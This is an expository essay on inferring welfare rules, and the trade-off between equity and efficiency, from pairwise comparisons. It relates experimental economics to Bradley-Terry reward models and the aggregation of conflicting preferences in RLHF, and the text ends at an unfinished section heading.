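# Recovering how people trade equity against efficiency from pairwise comparisons

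## Welfare rules, comparisons and reward models

Anyone who divides something among other people may have to choose between a larger total and a more equal division. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which two people will receive either (3, 0) or (1, 1), where each number is one person's payoff. The total is larger under (3, 0), but the worse-off person does better under (1, 1). Someone who picks (3, 0) behaves as if they were adding up the payoffs. Someone who picks (1, 1) may care only about the worse-off person or may dislike the gap between 3 and 0, and we can't tell which from this one choice.

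Experimental economists give people such choices to learn what they care about. Developers of language models collect answers of the same form ("which of these two is better?") and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives every option a score. Both groups can ask whether these answers reveal the rule behind the choices.

An allocation lists what each affected person, or recipient, gets. The judge, called an annotator in machine learning papers, is the person who compares allocations. In the cleanest case, the judge gets the same amount whatever they choose, so selfishness doesn't affect the choice.

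### Welfare rules

A welfare rule, or social welfare function, ranks allocations by assigning each one a number. If d recipients receive payoffs u₁, …, u_d, the sum rule, or utilitarian rule, scores the allocation by u₁ + … + u_d. Maximin, also called the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule, scores it by the smallest payoff. The Nash product scores it by u₁ × … × u_d, which favors a high total but penalizes any payoff close to zero.

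People often describe the conflict between these rules as equity against efficiency. Efficiency here means the total payoff. Economists also call an allocation efficient in the weaker, Pareto sense if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In that sense, neither (3, 0) nor (1, 1) beats the other.

All three rules belong to one family, the weighted power mean:

M(u; w, p) = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p), for p ≠ 0

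M(u; w, 0) = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × u_d^w_d

The payoffs are positive, and the weights w₁, …, w_d are non-negative and add up to 1. A judge who treats all recipients alike gives each the weight 1/d. The parameter of interest is p. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, list the special cases for equal weights. Setting p = 1 gives the average, which ranks allocations exactly as the sum does. Setting p = 0 gives the geometric mean, which ranks them as the Nash product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the minimum. As p rises towards infinity, it approaches the maximum, which they include mostly for completeness. The table shows the results for (9, 1) and (4, 4).

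| p | Rule | Value of (9, 1) | Value of (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum rule (as an average) | 5 | 4 |
| ½ | No common name | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | Nash product (as a geometric mean) | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 |
| −∞ | Maximin | 1 | 4 |

A judge with p above ½ picks (9, 1), and one with p below ½ picks (4, 4). For any finite p and equal weights, ranking by M is equivalent to applying a curve, set by p, to each payoff and averaging the results. At p = 1 the curve is a straight line. At p = 0 it is the logarithm, so raising someone from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising someone from 9 to 18. When p is below zero, the curve bends more sharply, so gains to people who already have a lot count for very little.

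Pardeshi and colleagues cite work by Cousins showing that the weighted power means are the only rules that satisfy a certain set of axioms, which is part of the family's appeal. The axioms include monotonicity (giving somebody more never makes an allocation worse) and scale invariance (multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change the ranking). No value of p can describe a judge who prefers (4, 4) to (9, 5) because the gap bothers them, since that preference violates monotonicity.

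A linear family makes room for such people:

W = a × (sum) + b × (minimum) − c × (spread)

Here a, b and c are non-negative numbers, and the spread can be any measure of the gaps between recipients, such as the sum of the differences between every pair. The formula becomes the sum rule when only a is above zero, and maximin when only b is. A positive c expresses inequality aversion, a willingness to give up some total to narrow the gaps. The judge from the last paragraph could have a = 1, b = 0 and c = 2, which gives (9, 5) a value of 14 − 8 = 6 and (4, 4) a value of 8.

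Two well-known models from experimental economics fit this formula when the judge has no stake. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, propose a "disinterested" criterion, δ × (minimum) + (1 − δ) × (sum), where δ lies between 0 and 1. This is the linear family with c = 0. In one experiment, participants with no stake chose whether two other people would receive (400, 400) or (750, 375). Choosing (400, 400) gives the worse-off person 25 more but lowers the total by 325, so the criterion favors it only if δ is above 0.93. Many participants chose the higher total, while others chose the higher minimum.

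The other model, by Fehr and Schmidt, concerns people who do have a stake. Person i, with payoff xᵢ in a group of n, has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × (sum of the gaps to those above i) − β/(n − 1) × (sum of the gaps to those below i)

with α at least as large as β. If the experimenter holds xᵢ fixed, only the gaps are left to matter. These are still gaps between i and the others, however. For a judge who stands outside the allocation altogether, the natural counterpart is the gaps among the recipients, and that is the c term.

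Researchers dispute whether the c term is needed. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, found that the total and the minimum both influenced choices, and that the Fehr-Schmidt gaps added nothing significant to a model that already contained those two. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that this result depends strongly on the participants, who were undergraduates in economics and business administration. If they are right, the size of c varies between groups of judges, and setting it to zero in advance would be rash.

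### Fitting a reward model

Real judges waver and make mistakes, so a statistical model of their answers has to work with probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score r and assumes that

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is one of a wider class, the random utility models, in which choices vary because the utility behind them contains a random part.

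Suppose (1, 1) has a score of 1.5 and (3, 0) a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that a judge picks (1, 1). A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would therefore give the same probability as 1.5 and 0.5.

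Developers fit the scores by making the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimising a loss, the sum over all comparisons of −log P(the option the judge chose). With the scores above, each answer in favour of (1, 1) adds 0.31 to the loss and each answer in favour of (3, 0) adds 1.31. If judges picked (1, 1) in 73 cases out of 100, the loss is lowest when (1, 1) scores about 1 higher than (3, 0).

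For a language model, the options are alternative responses to a prompt. The standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training only this layer is a logistic regression on the differences between the representations of the two responses.

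The same regression works for allocations. If the features are the sum, the minimum and the spread, the coefficients are a, b and −c, multiplied by a common factor that reflects how consistently the judge answers. Engelmann and Strobel did essentially this two decades ago, with choices among three allocations instead of two, and called it a conditional logit model. Each participant made only one choice, so the estimates describe, in their words, the preferences of an "average subject".

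After fitting, the score becomes a target. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely maximise the score alone, because a model that drifts far from its starting point tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. They maximise instead

(expected score) − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β (unrelated to the β of Fehr and Schmidt) sets how hard training pushes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score). A score difference of 1 thus multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 148 when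 β is 5. A mistake in the scores that looks small at the fitting stage can end up deciding what the model writes.

### One judge's rule, and the rule for combining judges

The first of two easily confused questions is whether a single judge's comparisons of allocations reveal the welfare rule the judge follows. The payoffs are visible and go to other people, but how the judge trades one recipient's payoff against another's is unknown. Pardeshi and colleagues study this question for policy makers, such as the American health officials who opened and closed schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. They prove that if the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of recipients.

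The other question is which rule a reward model applies to the judges themselves when many of them disagree. Suppose developers fit a single model, called a pooled model, to everybody's answers without recording who gave them. The people with conflicting interests are now the judges, and the relevant payoffs are how much each judge values each option. Nobody recorded those payoffs, and in most cases nobody chose a rule for trading them off.

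Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one reward to conflicting answers is still a way of aggregating preferences, not just statistical estimation. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the implicit rule ranks options by Borda score, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says this kind of reward learning "can behave like a hidden social welfare function". In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue more generally that anyone who optimises an unweighted average over people has already taken a position on how benefits should be distributed among them, even if the average looks neutral.

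Suppose three judges compare (3, 0) with (1, 1). Two always follow maximin and pick (1, 1), while the third always follows the sum rule and picks (3, 0). In the pooled data, (1, 1) wins two times out of three, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it log 2, or about 0.69, higher than (3, 0). A single hesitant judge who picked (1, 1) two times out of three would produce the same number. An analyst who kept the three sets of answers separate could learn each judge's rule from enough well-chosen pairs, but the pooled score would still describe none of the judges.

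Judges may also have no views on distribution and vote for whichever response suits them. Their votes then don't reveal anyone's welfare rule, but a model fitted to their pooled votes still resolves the conflict between them.

### What "identified" means

Both questions depend on the econometric concept of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data would fit only one value of it. Having too few answers makes an estimate imprecise, which more answers can fix. But if a quantity is not identified, more answers of the same kind will not determine its value.

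If a judge follows a power mean with equal weights, makes no mistakes and chooses (4, 4) over (9, 1), their p must be below ½. Repeating the same comparison reveals nothing more, so the Nash product, maximin and p = 0.4 all remain possible. If the judge does make mistakes, the frequency of each answer gives some extra information, but the amount of noise in their choices is also unknown. A 73% share for (4, 4) could mean a p just under ½ with little noise, or a much lower p with more noise. Comparisons between different pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

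With two recipients, no set of allocations, however large or varied, can separate concern for the worst-off (b) from dislike of gaps (c). The minimum always equals half the sum minus half the gap, so maximin is the same function as a rule that uses only the sum and the gap in those proportions. Engelmann and Strobel had a similar problem with three people. In all their treatments, an exact equation linked the two Fehr-Schmidt terms to the total and the chooser's own payoff, so they could not estimate all four effects at once and had to drop or merge terms.

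Bradley-Terry scores are not fully identified either. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed set of options, the data determine the scores up to an added constant, provided that a chain of recorded wins leads from every option to every other. This ambiguity is harmless because adding the same constant to every score changes neither the predicted answers nor the trained model. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. Several reward functions will often fit equally well even with infinite data, and that matters only if they lead to different results in the intended use.

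By that test, the confusion between b and c is harmless if there are only ever two recipients, but not if there are three. Suppose the options are (12, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2), and spread is the sum of the gaps between every pair. Maximin scores (12, 3, 3) higher, by 3 to 2. Half the sum minus half the spread scores (2, 2, 2) higher, by 3 to 0, although everyone gets less. Two judges using these rules would agree on every two-recipient question but disagree here, and fitting a model only to two-recipient questions would give no basis for choosing between their rules.

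Pooled data can fail in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response that is worth 2 to every annotator and another that is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the Nash product favours the first response. Half the annotators would choose each response, just as they would if the whole population were indifferent between the two. If each annotator answers only one question, the data cannot distinguish these populations, however many annotators there are. Two answers from each can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions about how their preferences are structured, but only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person.

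## Deciding what is to be recovered

Suppose a dataset does record who gave each answer, and everyone has answered enough questions to fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person. The analyst then has a list of scores for each person and needs a welfare rule to combine the lists. Maximin and the Nash product give no definite result on such scores. They do give one when a judge compares amounts of money or years of life for other people, but the judge's reasons are then hard to infer from the choices. The analyst has to decide what the payoffs are before trying to recover a rule over them.

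### Scores inferred from people's own choices

Suppose two people must both live with either option a or option b, and each has compared the options many times with only their own interests in mind. Person 1's answers give a and b scores of 2 and 0, so person 1 picks a 88% of the time. Person 2's answers give them scores of 0 and 1, so person 2 picks b 73% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores are determined only up to an added constant, which matters when we compare scores between people but not when we look at one person's scores alone.

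| Scores (person 1, person 2) | a | b | Maximin picks | Nash product picks | Sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | tie | tie | a |
| 5 added to person 2's scores | (2, 5) | (0, 6) | a | a | a |
| 5 added to person 1's scores | (7, 0) | (5, 1) | b | b | a |

All three rows imply the same choice probabilities. Adding 5 to one person's scores raises each option's total by 5, so the sum favours a in all three rows, but which option the other two rules favour depends on the constant. A penalty for the gap between the two people would also make the choice depend on the constant. Fitting software has to fix the constants, for instance by setting one option's score to zero. If it sets b to zero for both people, their scores for a are 2 and −1, and maximin picks b. If it sets a to zero instead, their scores for b are −2 and 1, and maximin picks a.

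The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, illustrates the difference between comparing gains and comparing levels with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, you have to compare how much each friend would gain, but you don't have to know which of them is better off to begin with. The sum rule requires only comparisons of gains, whereas maximin requires comparing levels to establish who is worse off, and people's answers about a and b contain no information about that.

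Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They consider a welfare rule f that takes each user type's score for an option and returns a single number. They require f to rank the options the same way whichever of the equally well-fitting sets of scores the analyst uses. They assume that the data leave a separate constant undetermined for each type, that the options are varied enough for the scores to take any value in some interval, and that f is continuous or monotone. They conclude that f must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant.

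The proof is short. Write r for the list of scores that one option receives and c for any list of constants. Since adding c can't change the ranking, the authors argue that the value of moving from one list to another can depend only on the difference between them:

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

Setting c = −r₁ gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r). Substituting this back gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), and any continuous or monotone ψ that satisfies this equation is linear.

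The first step goes slightly further than the premise allows, because the premise concerns rankings and the equation concerns differences in value. For example, if r₁ and r₂ now stand for two people's scores, the rule e^(r₁ + r₂) ranks options the same way whatever the constants are. It isn't affine, but it ranks options exactly as the sum r₁ + r₂ does. We can safely conclude only that f must rank options as some weighted sum would, which still excludes maximin and the Nash product.

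The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal ones because they think counting some people more than others would need a strong justification. They also show that even the equal-weight average can't be learned from anonymous answers. The theorem applies only to rules that judge an option by people's scores for that option alone, so it doesn't cover Borda scores, which also depend on the other options. It also gives no moral reason to prefer the sum, so someone who believes in maximin can accept the theorem and conclude that they need a different kind of data.

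They could also assume the missing zero point, as Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) do in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Zhong and colleagues fit separate scores for each party, which can be a person or a group, and then look for the policy with the highest sum, Nash product or minimum. Each party's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features plus a constant C₀, which is the same for all parties and large enough to keep every score positive. Zhong and colleagues note that C₀ cancels out of every comparison but may affect which policy is best. With C₀ = 5, for example, two responses might score (9, 1) and (4, 4), and the Nash product favours (4, 4) by 16 to 9. With C₀ = 10, the same comparison data would give (14, 6) and (9, 9), and the Nash product favours (14, 6) by 84 to 81. As C₀ grows, the Nash product comes to rank options as the sum does.

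Changing C₀ doesn't affect which option maximin picks, because it shifts everybody's scores by the same amount, but adding different constants to different parties' scores can. In an example from the same paper, one party scores three options A, B and C as 1, ½ and 0, and the other scores them as 0, ½ and 1. Maximin picks B, which looks like the natural compromise. If we add 1 to the first party's scores, which changes none of its answers, maximin picks C, the first party's least favourite. Methods that impose maximin across groups of annotators, such as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), therefore depend on the zero point of each group's scores.

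Bargaining theory has a less arbitrary zero point. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists versions of the Nash and egalitarian rules that subtract from each party's value whatever that party would get if the negotiation failed. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores then doesn't change their gains. Suppose that in the case of a and b the fallback scores −1 for person 1 and −3 for person 2. Option a gives them gains of 3 and 3, option b gives them gains of 1 and 4, and maximin over the gains picks a. However, this protects the person who gains least from the decision, who may not be the worst off.

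### The sum needs a common unit

Adding different people's scores makes sense only if a difference of 1 means the same for everybody, but Bradley-Terry scores measure differences relative to the noise in each person's answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the noise explicit by dividing each score difference by a temperature T. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every score difference. A simulated labeler who got a pair right 90% of the time would then get it right 75% of the time.

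Person 2, who picks b 73% of the time, might therefore care half as much about the decision as person 1 and answer with the same amount of noise. Or the true difference for person 2 might be 3 instead of 1, with three times the noise. Person 2's answers would look the same in both cases, but in the second, b has the higher total, by 3 to 2.

Statisticians know this problem from ordinary regressions. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) recounts Allison's 1999 warning that two groups' logit coefficients can differ even when the effects are the same, if unmeasured influences vary more in one group than in the other. In work on language models, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes one noise level for all users, as do the welfare bounds that Halpern and colleagues survey. The theorem of Shirali and colleagues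 also needs this assumption, because it uses a single curve to turn everybody's score differences into probabilities. Without that assumption, we could stretch each person's scores as well as shift them. Whenever two people disagree, stretching one person's scores far enough reverses the ranking given by a weighted sum, unless the other person has all the weight. The test that eliminated maximin would then eliminate every weighted sum except those that give one person all the weight.

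Researchers can estimate each annotator's noise if all annotators share the same underlying scores. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses such a model, in which annotator u prefers i to j with probability σ(γ_u(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ is the logistic function, sᵢ is the score of item i and γ_u is the annotator's reliability. An annotator whose answers only loosely track the common scores gets a low γ_u. But if each annotator has their own scores, the data determine only the product of γ_u and those scores, however many questions the annotator answers.

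One response is to give up on measured differences and use only how each person ranks the policies. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) favour voting methods, which do this, because doubling one person's reward function leaves that person's best policy unchanged but can change the group's. Another is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. In the example with a and b, this produces a tie, because with only two options it amounts to counting votes. The same two sets of answers have now given three results: a wins if the noise is equal, b wins if person 2 is three times as noisy, and neither wins after rescaling.

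Treating noise as equal can also be a deliberate choice of unit rather than a guess about people. Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that we compare people's utilities by counting just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a person can reliably detect. Psychologists typically define "reliably" as 75% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a choice probability of 75% always corresponds to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1, so adding people's scores without rescaling them is much the same as following Edgeworth's suggestion.

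Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend this unit. They prove that society should maximise a weighted sum, where each person's weight is one divided by their threshold, from one main axiom: if a change affects only one person, society prefers it exactly when that person does. They argue that this fits common intuitions. For example, a disabled person is likely to notice every extra 100 metres between the car park and the door, while others may not. The idea is less attractive for annotators, because haste or confusing instructions can add noise to their answers, and a careful annotator would then count for more than a hurried one who cares just as much.

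Money is another candidate. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking labelers how much they would pay for the better response, on the grounds that $5 really is five times $1, and then dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. Rich labelers would otherwise have more influence, because, as Argenziano and Gilboa put it, most people would agree that giving up $100 is easier for a rich person than for a poor one. But dividing in this way assumes that everybody's preferences are equally strong overall.

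*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) gives the most general account of what a common unit is. It describes the unit as an imaginary commodity, a rule for adding t units of something to any state of society. People's utilities are comparable if adding t units always raises each person's utility by t. A planner who relies on such comparisons, and otherwise accepts the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem, must add up people's utilities. But the same preferences can have several common units, and each can give a different sum, so someone has to choose the unit first. For people who maximise expected utility, three familiar rules are sums in different units: adding the utilities, adding them after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, and multiplying them (which gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms).

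*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) to justify summing the utilities of language model users. The theorem assumes that every person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by their expected utility. If society also treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, it must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. These utilities describe how people choose between gambles, whereas Bradley-Terry scores describe how consistently annotators choose one definite response over another. The theorem does not guarantee that the two scales agree.

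### When the payoffs are known

If a judge compares allocations of money, the zero point and the unit are both visible, and it is clear who has least. According to Harsanyi, Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with maximin, at first seemed to define the worst-off person as the one with the lowest utility, but later as the one with the smallest amount of "primary goods", the resources people need whatever else they want. Maximin over resources doesn't require anyone to compare states of mind.

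The judge's rule over payoffs can then be recovered from suitable comparisons, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. A judge who is indifferent between (9, 1) and (4, 4) has p = ½ if the power mean is the right family. This judge may think that the value of money to a person is its square root, so each extra unit does less good to someone who already has a lot. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. If the judge wants the largest total value, the two allocations tie because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. Alternatively, the judge may think that every unit does the same amount of good to whoever receives it, but that benefits to the worse off matter more. Applying the square root for that reason gives the same tie.

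Mixtures of the two are also possible. If the judge believes that utility is x^k and then raises each person's utility to the power q before adding, the choices depend only on the product kq. A product of ½ could mean k = ½ and q = 1, or k = 1 and q = ½. It could also mean k = ¼ and q = 2, in which case the judge gives extra weight to people with more utility, although the judge's choices about money look egalitarian. No comparison between allocations of money can distinguish these cases.

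In 1970, the economist Anthony Atkinson built a well-known measure of inequality on the same family of curves. His parameter ε, usually called inequality aversion, equals 1 − p. When ε = ½, the allocation (9, 1) is as good as giving both people 4, so the judge would give up to a fifth of the total of 10 for equality. That figure describes the judge's choices correctly under either interpretation, but a dislike of inequality may not have produced it, despite the parameter's name.

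The ambiguity is harmless if the next decision divides the same kind of payoff among similar people. But suppose it divides years of life, and each additional year is worth the same to the person who lives it. A judge who was only adding up utilities now prefers (9, 1) to (4, 4), because the totals are 10 and 8, while a judge who gives priority to the worse off is still indifferent. The two interpretations can also lead to different choices when the recipients differ in wealth or need, because those differences change how much a given sum benefits each of them.

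The size of the stakes is some evidence of whether diminishing marginal utility explains a judge's egalitarian choices. If the recipients already have 100 each, and the value of money is the square root of a person's total wealth, (9, 1) is about as good as 4.96 for both, close to the 5 that the sum rule would give. A judge who knows about the 100 and is still indifferent between (9, 1) and (4, 4) must either be ignoring what the recipients already own or care about how this particular amount is shared. Diminishing marginal utility is therefore a weak explanation for egalitarian choices over small sums, but a much better one for choices about people's whole incomes.

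### Where the judge stands

So far the judge has been a spectator with no stake in the answer. That keeps selfishness out of the data, but a spectator also loses nothing by answering carelessly or by saying whatever sounds respectable.

A judge with a stake is one of the recipients. Someone who would receive the 9 may choose (9, 1) because they want the larger total or because they want the 9. Suppose the judge's true p is ½, but they put a weight of 0.7 on themselves and 0.3 on the other person. If they would receive the 9, they value (9, 1) at 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, the same as 5.76 for each person. An analyst who assumes equal weights will estimate p at about 1.5, as if the judge liked inequality. If the judge would receive the 1, they value the allocation at only 1.6, the same as 2.56 for each person, and the estimate falls to about −0.3, even though the judge's views haven't changed.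 The analyst can avoid this mistake by putting the same judge in both positions and estimating the weight on self together with p. If the aim is to predict how people will behave when their own money is involved, the analyst also wants to know the weight on self.

The third position is behind a veil of ignorance, where the judge will be one of the recipients but doesn't yet know which. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being each recipient and argued that the judge would maximise average utility. Rawls gave the judge no probabilities to work with, and argued that they would make the worst-off recipient as well off as possible.

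Experimenters who use a veil usually have to state the chances of being each recipient, and once they do, risk aversion affects the estimate. With equal chances, choosing between (9, 1) and (4, 4) means choosing between a coin toss for 9 or 1 and a certain 4. A completely selfish person whose utility is the square root of money is indifferent, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. The analyst again gets p = ½, but from someone who may not care about the other recipient at all. In this setting, economists call 1 − p the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and it equals Atkinson's ε.

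Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is a defect. Harsanyi held that choices between gambles give differences in utility a real meaning. If someone prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of A or B′, then moving from A to A′ is worth more to them than moving from B to B′. He acknowledged an objection by Arrow and Rawls that such choices only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Amartya Sen made a related point in 1976, which the economist John Weymark later formalised and *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* revisits. If the function that describes a person's choices between gambles were, say, the square root of their well-being, Harsanyi's sum would add up square roots of well-being. That gives priority to the worse off, and it would be odd to call it utilitarian. The ambiguity between kinds of curve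 therefore also arises within the theory that was supposed to provide the utilities.

An experimenter can partly deal with this problem by having the same person choose between gambles that affect nobody else. If these choices also imply p = ½, risk aversion is enough to explain the person's choices behind the veil. If they imply p = 0.8, the person is less averse to risk than their choices behind the veil suggest, and concern for the worse off could explain the difference.

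In these examples the positions differ only in money. In real societies, the person behind the veil would also have to imagine having other people's tastes. Harsanyi's "extended utility function" V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ) therefore depends on a position's resources Aᵢ and its occupant's psychological characteristics Rᵢ. The true V would be the same for everybody, but each of us has only a rough estimate of it. Harsanyi expected our errors to be worst for people whose cultural and social background differs greatly from ours.

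### Which target for which purpose

| Purpose | What to recover | Whom to ask | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one option for people whose interests conflict | Each person's utilities, to be added up | The people affected, keeping their answers separate | The unit that makes utilities comparable |
| Protect whoever is worst off | Levels of resources or well-being | Nobody, if records of resources exist; otherwise use a measure with a common zero point | That the measure tracks how well off people are |
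| Imitate how judges divide a given kind of payoff | A rule over the payoffs themselves | Spectators | That future payoffs and recipients will be similar |
| Learn how much extra weight judges give to the worse off | The curve that remains after allowing for diminishing marginal utility | Spectators, with separate evidence of what the payoffs are worth to recipients | That this evidence measures utility |
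| Predict votes or choices in which people have a stake | The rule and the weight on self together | People with a stake, in more than one position | That the stakes resemble the real ones |
| Find a division people would accept before knowing their own place | Choices behind a veil | Future recipients, who also choose between private gambles | Whether attitudes to risk should count |

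## Choosing pairs that tell the rules apart

Even when the payoffs are known and the judge is a spectator, the analyst has to decide which allocations to show. A pair is informative only if the candidate rules disagree about it. Engelmann and Strobel give an example in which person 2 divides money among three people and can choose (9, 8, 4) or (8, 8, 8). The second allocation has the larger total, the higher minimum and equal payoffs, so picking it doesn't reveal which of these person 2 cares about. A third option, (11, 10, 9), has the largest total, the highest minimum and the most money for person 2, so anyone who still picks (8, 8, 8) when it is available must want equality for its own sake.

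### A ladder of two-person pairs

The simplest informative pairs compare an unequal allocation with an equal one. The power mean of (x, x) is x for every p, while the power mean of an unequal allocation rises with p. Their ranking can therefore reverse only once, at the value of p where the unequal allocation's power mean equals x.

| Pair | Value of the unequal allocation at the cut-off | Cut-off |
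|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) or (2, 2) | (3 + 1)/2 = 2 | p = 1 |
| (9, 1) or (4, 4) | ((√9 + √1)/2)² = 4 | p = ½ |
| (4, 1) or (2, 2) | √(4 × 1) = 2 | p = 0 |
| (6, 2) or (3, 3) | 2/(1/6 + 1/2) = 3 | p = −1 |

A judge picks the equal allocation if their p is below the pair's cut-off and the unequal one if it is above. Someone with p = 0.3 picks (2, 2) and (4, 4) in the first two pairs, then (4, 1) and (6, 2) in the other two. If the judge makes no mistakes, these four choices show that p is between 0 and ½. A judge who always picks the equal allocation has a p below −1, a range that includes maximin, and one who always picks the unequal allocation has a p above 1.

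Only five of the sixteen possible sets of answers fit any value of p. The other eleven indicate a mistake or a rule outside the family. This is a weak check, because a judge who answered by coin toss would pass it 31% of the time. With eight pairs the figure falls to 3.5%.

Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, describe a longer ladder by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann. For every whole number x from 0 to 20, each participant chose between £20 for themselves with nothing for another person, and £x for both. Of the 72 participants, 61 answered consistently, meaning that if they accepted one equal split, they accepted every larger one. Their cut-offs ranged from 0 to 20.

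That ladder measures selfishness as well as concern for the other person. It would also work badly for spectators, because the power mean of (20, 0) is 0 for any p at or below 0, so the Nash product and maximin both rank every positive equal split above it. Replacing (20, 0) with (20, 1) separates the two rules, because the Nash product ranks (20, 1) above any equal split of less than 4.47 each, while maximin ranks it above only those of less than 1 each.

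### What a cut-off leaves open

The ladder doesn't show that the judge follows a power mean. Under Charness and Rabin's criterion, δ × (minimum) + (1 − δ) × (sum), the four pairs have cut-offs at δ = 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.67. If the judge instead uses the sum minus c times the gap, the cut-offs are c = 0, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5. The pairs are in the same order under all three rules, so the judge with p = 0.3 gives the same four answers as one with δ = 0.45 or c = 0.3.

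Adding the same amount to every payoff can separate a power mean from the linear rules. For example, adding 100 to each payoff in (9, 1) and (4, 4) gives (109, 101) and (104, 104). The linear rules rank the new pair as they ranked the old one. Under a power mean, the equal allocation now ranks higher only if p is below about −12.6, so a judge who follows the Nash product would switch from (4, 4) to (109, 101).

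With only two recipients, no pair of allocations can separate concern for the minimum from dislike of gaps. With three, the analyst can hold the sum and the minimum fixed and vary the gaps. For example, (10, 4, 4) and (7, 7, 4) both add up to 18 and have a minimum of 4, so the sum rule, maximin and every mixture of the two rank them equally. If spread is the sum of the gaps between every pair of recipients, it is 12 in the first allocation and 6 in the second, so a judge who dislikes gaps picks (7, 7, 4).

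However, that choice doesn't prove a dislike of gaps. Every power mean with a finite p below 1 also ranks (7, 7, 4) higher, because it depends on the middle recipient's amount as well as the lowest. The Nash product, for example, is 196 for (7, 7, 4) and 160 for (10, 4, 4).

A similar construction isolates the minimum. The allocations (11, 5, 5) and (10, 7, 4) have the same total, 21, and the same spread, 12, so a linear judge has a reason to choose (11, 5, 5) only if they put some weight on the worst-off person. But the pair can mislead anyone estimating p. Power means favour (11, 5, 5) when p is below about −0.7 or above 1, so choosing it is consistent with two very different kinds of judge. This ambiguity never arises when one allocation in the pair is perfectly equal.

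Cox and Sadiraj (2010), in *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*, used this method on four-person groups. The chooser always received $15. In one treatment, the other three would receive (5, 7, 38), (5, 11, 11) or (5, 20, 20). The lowest payoff was the same in all three options, and the first had the largest total. Only 5 of 33 people chose it, while 70% chose (5, 20, 20). In another treatment, the total was fixed, and only 2 of 32 people chose the option with the highest minimum, (9, 10, 26). Instead, 88% chose (8, 17, 20), where the lowest payoff is a dollar less but the next lowest is seven dollars more.

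Charness and Rabin's criterion fails both tests because people between the top and the bottom affect it only through the total. A power mean with any p between about −3.7 and 0.6 makes both majority choices, and so do some rules that penalise gaps. These two treatments are therefore better for ruling out the criterion than for identifying its replacement.

### Would the judge make everyone worse off?

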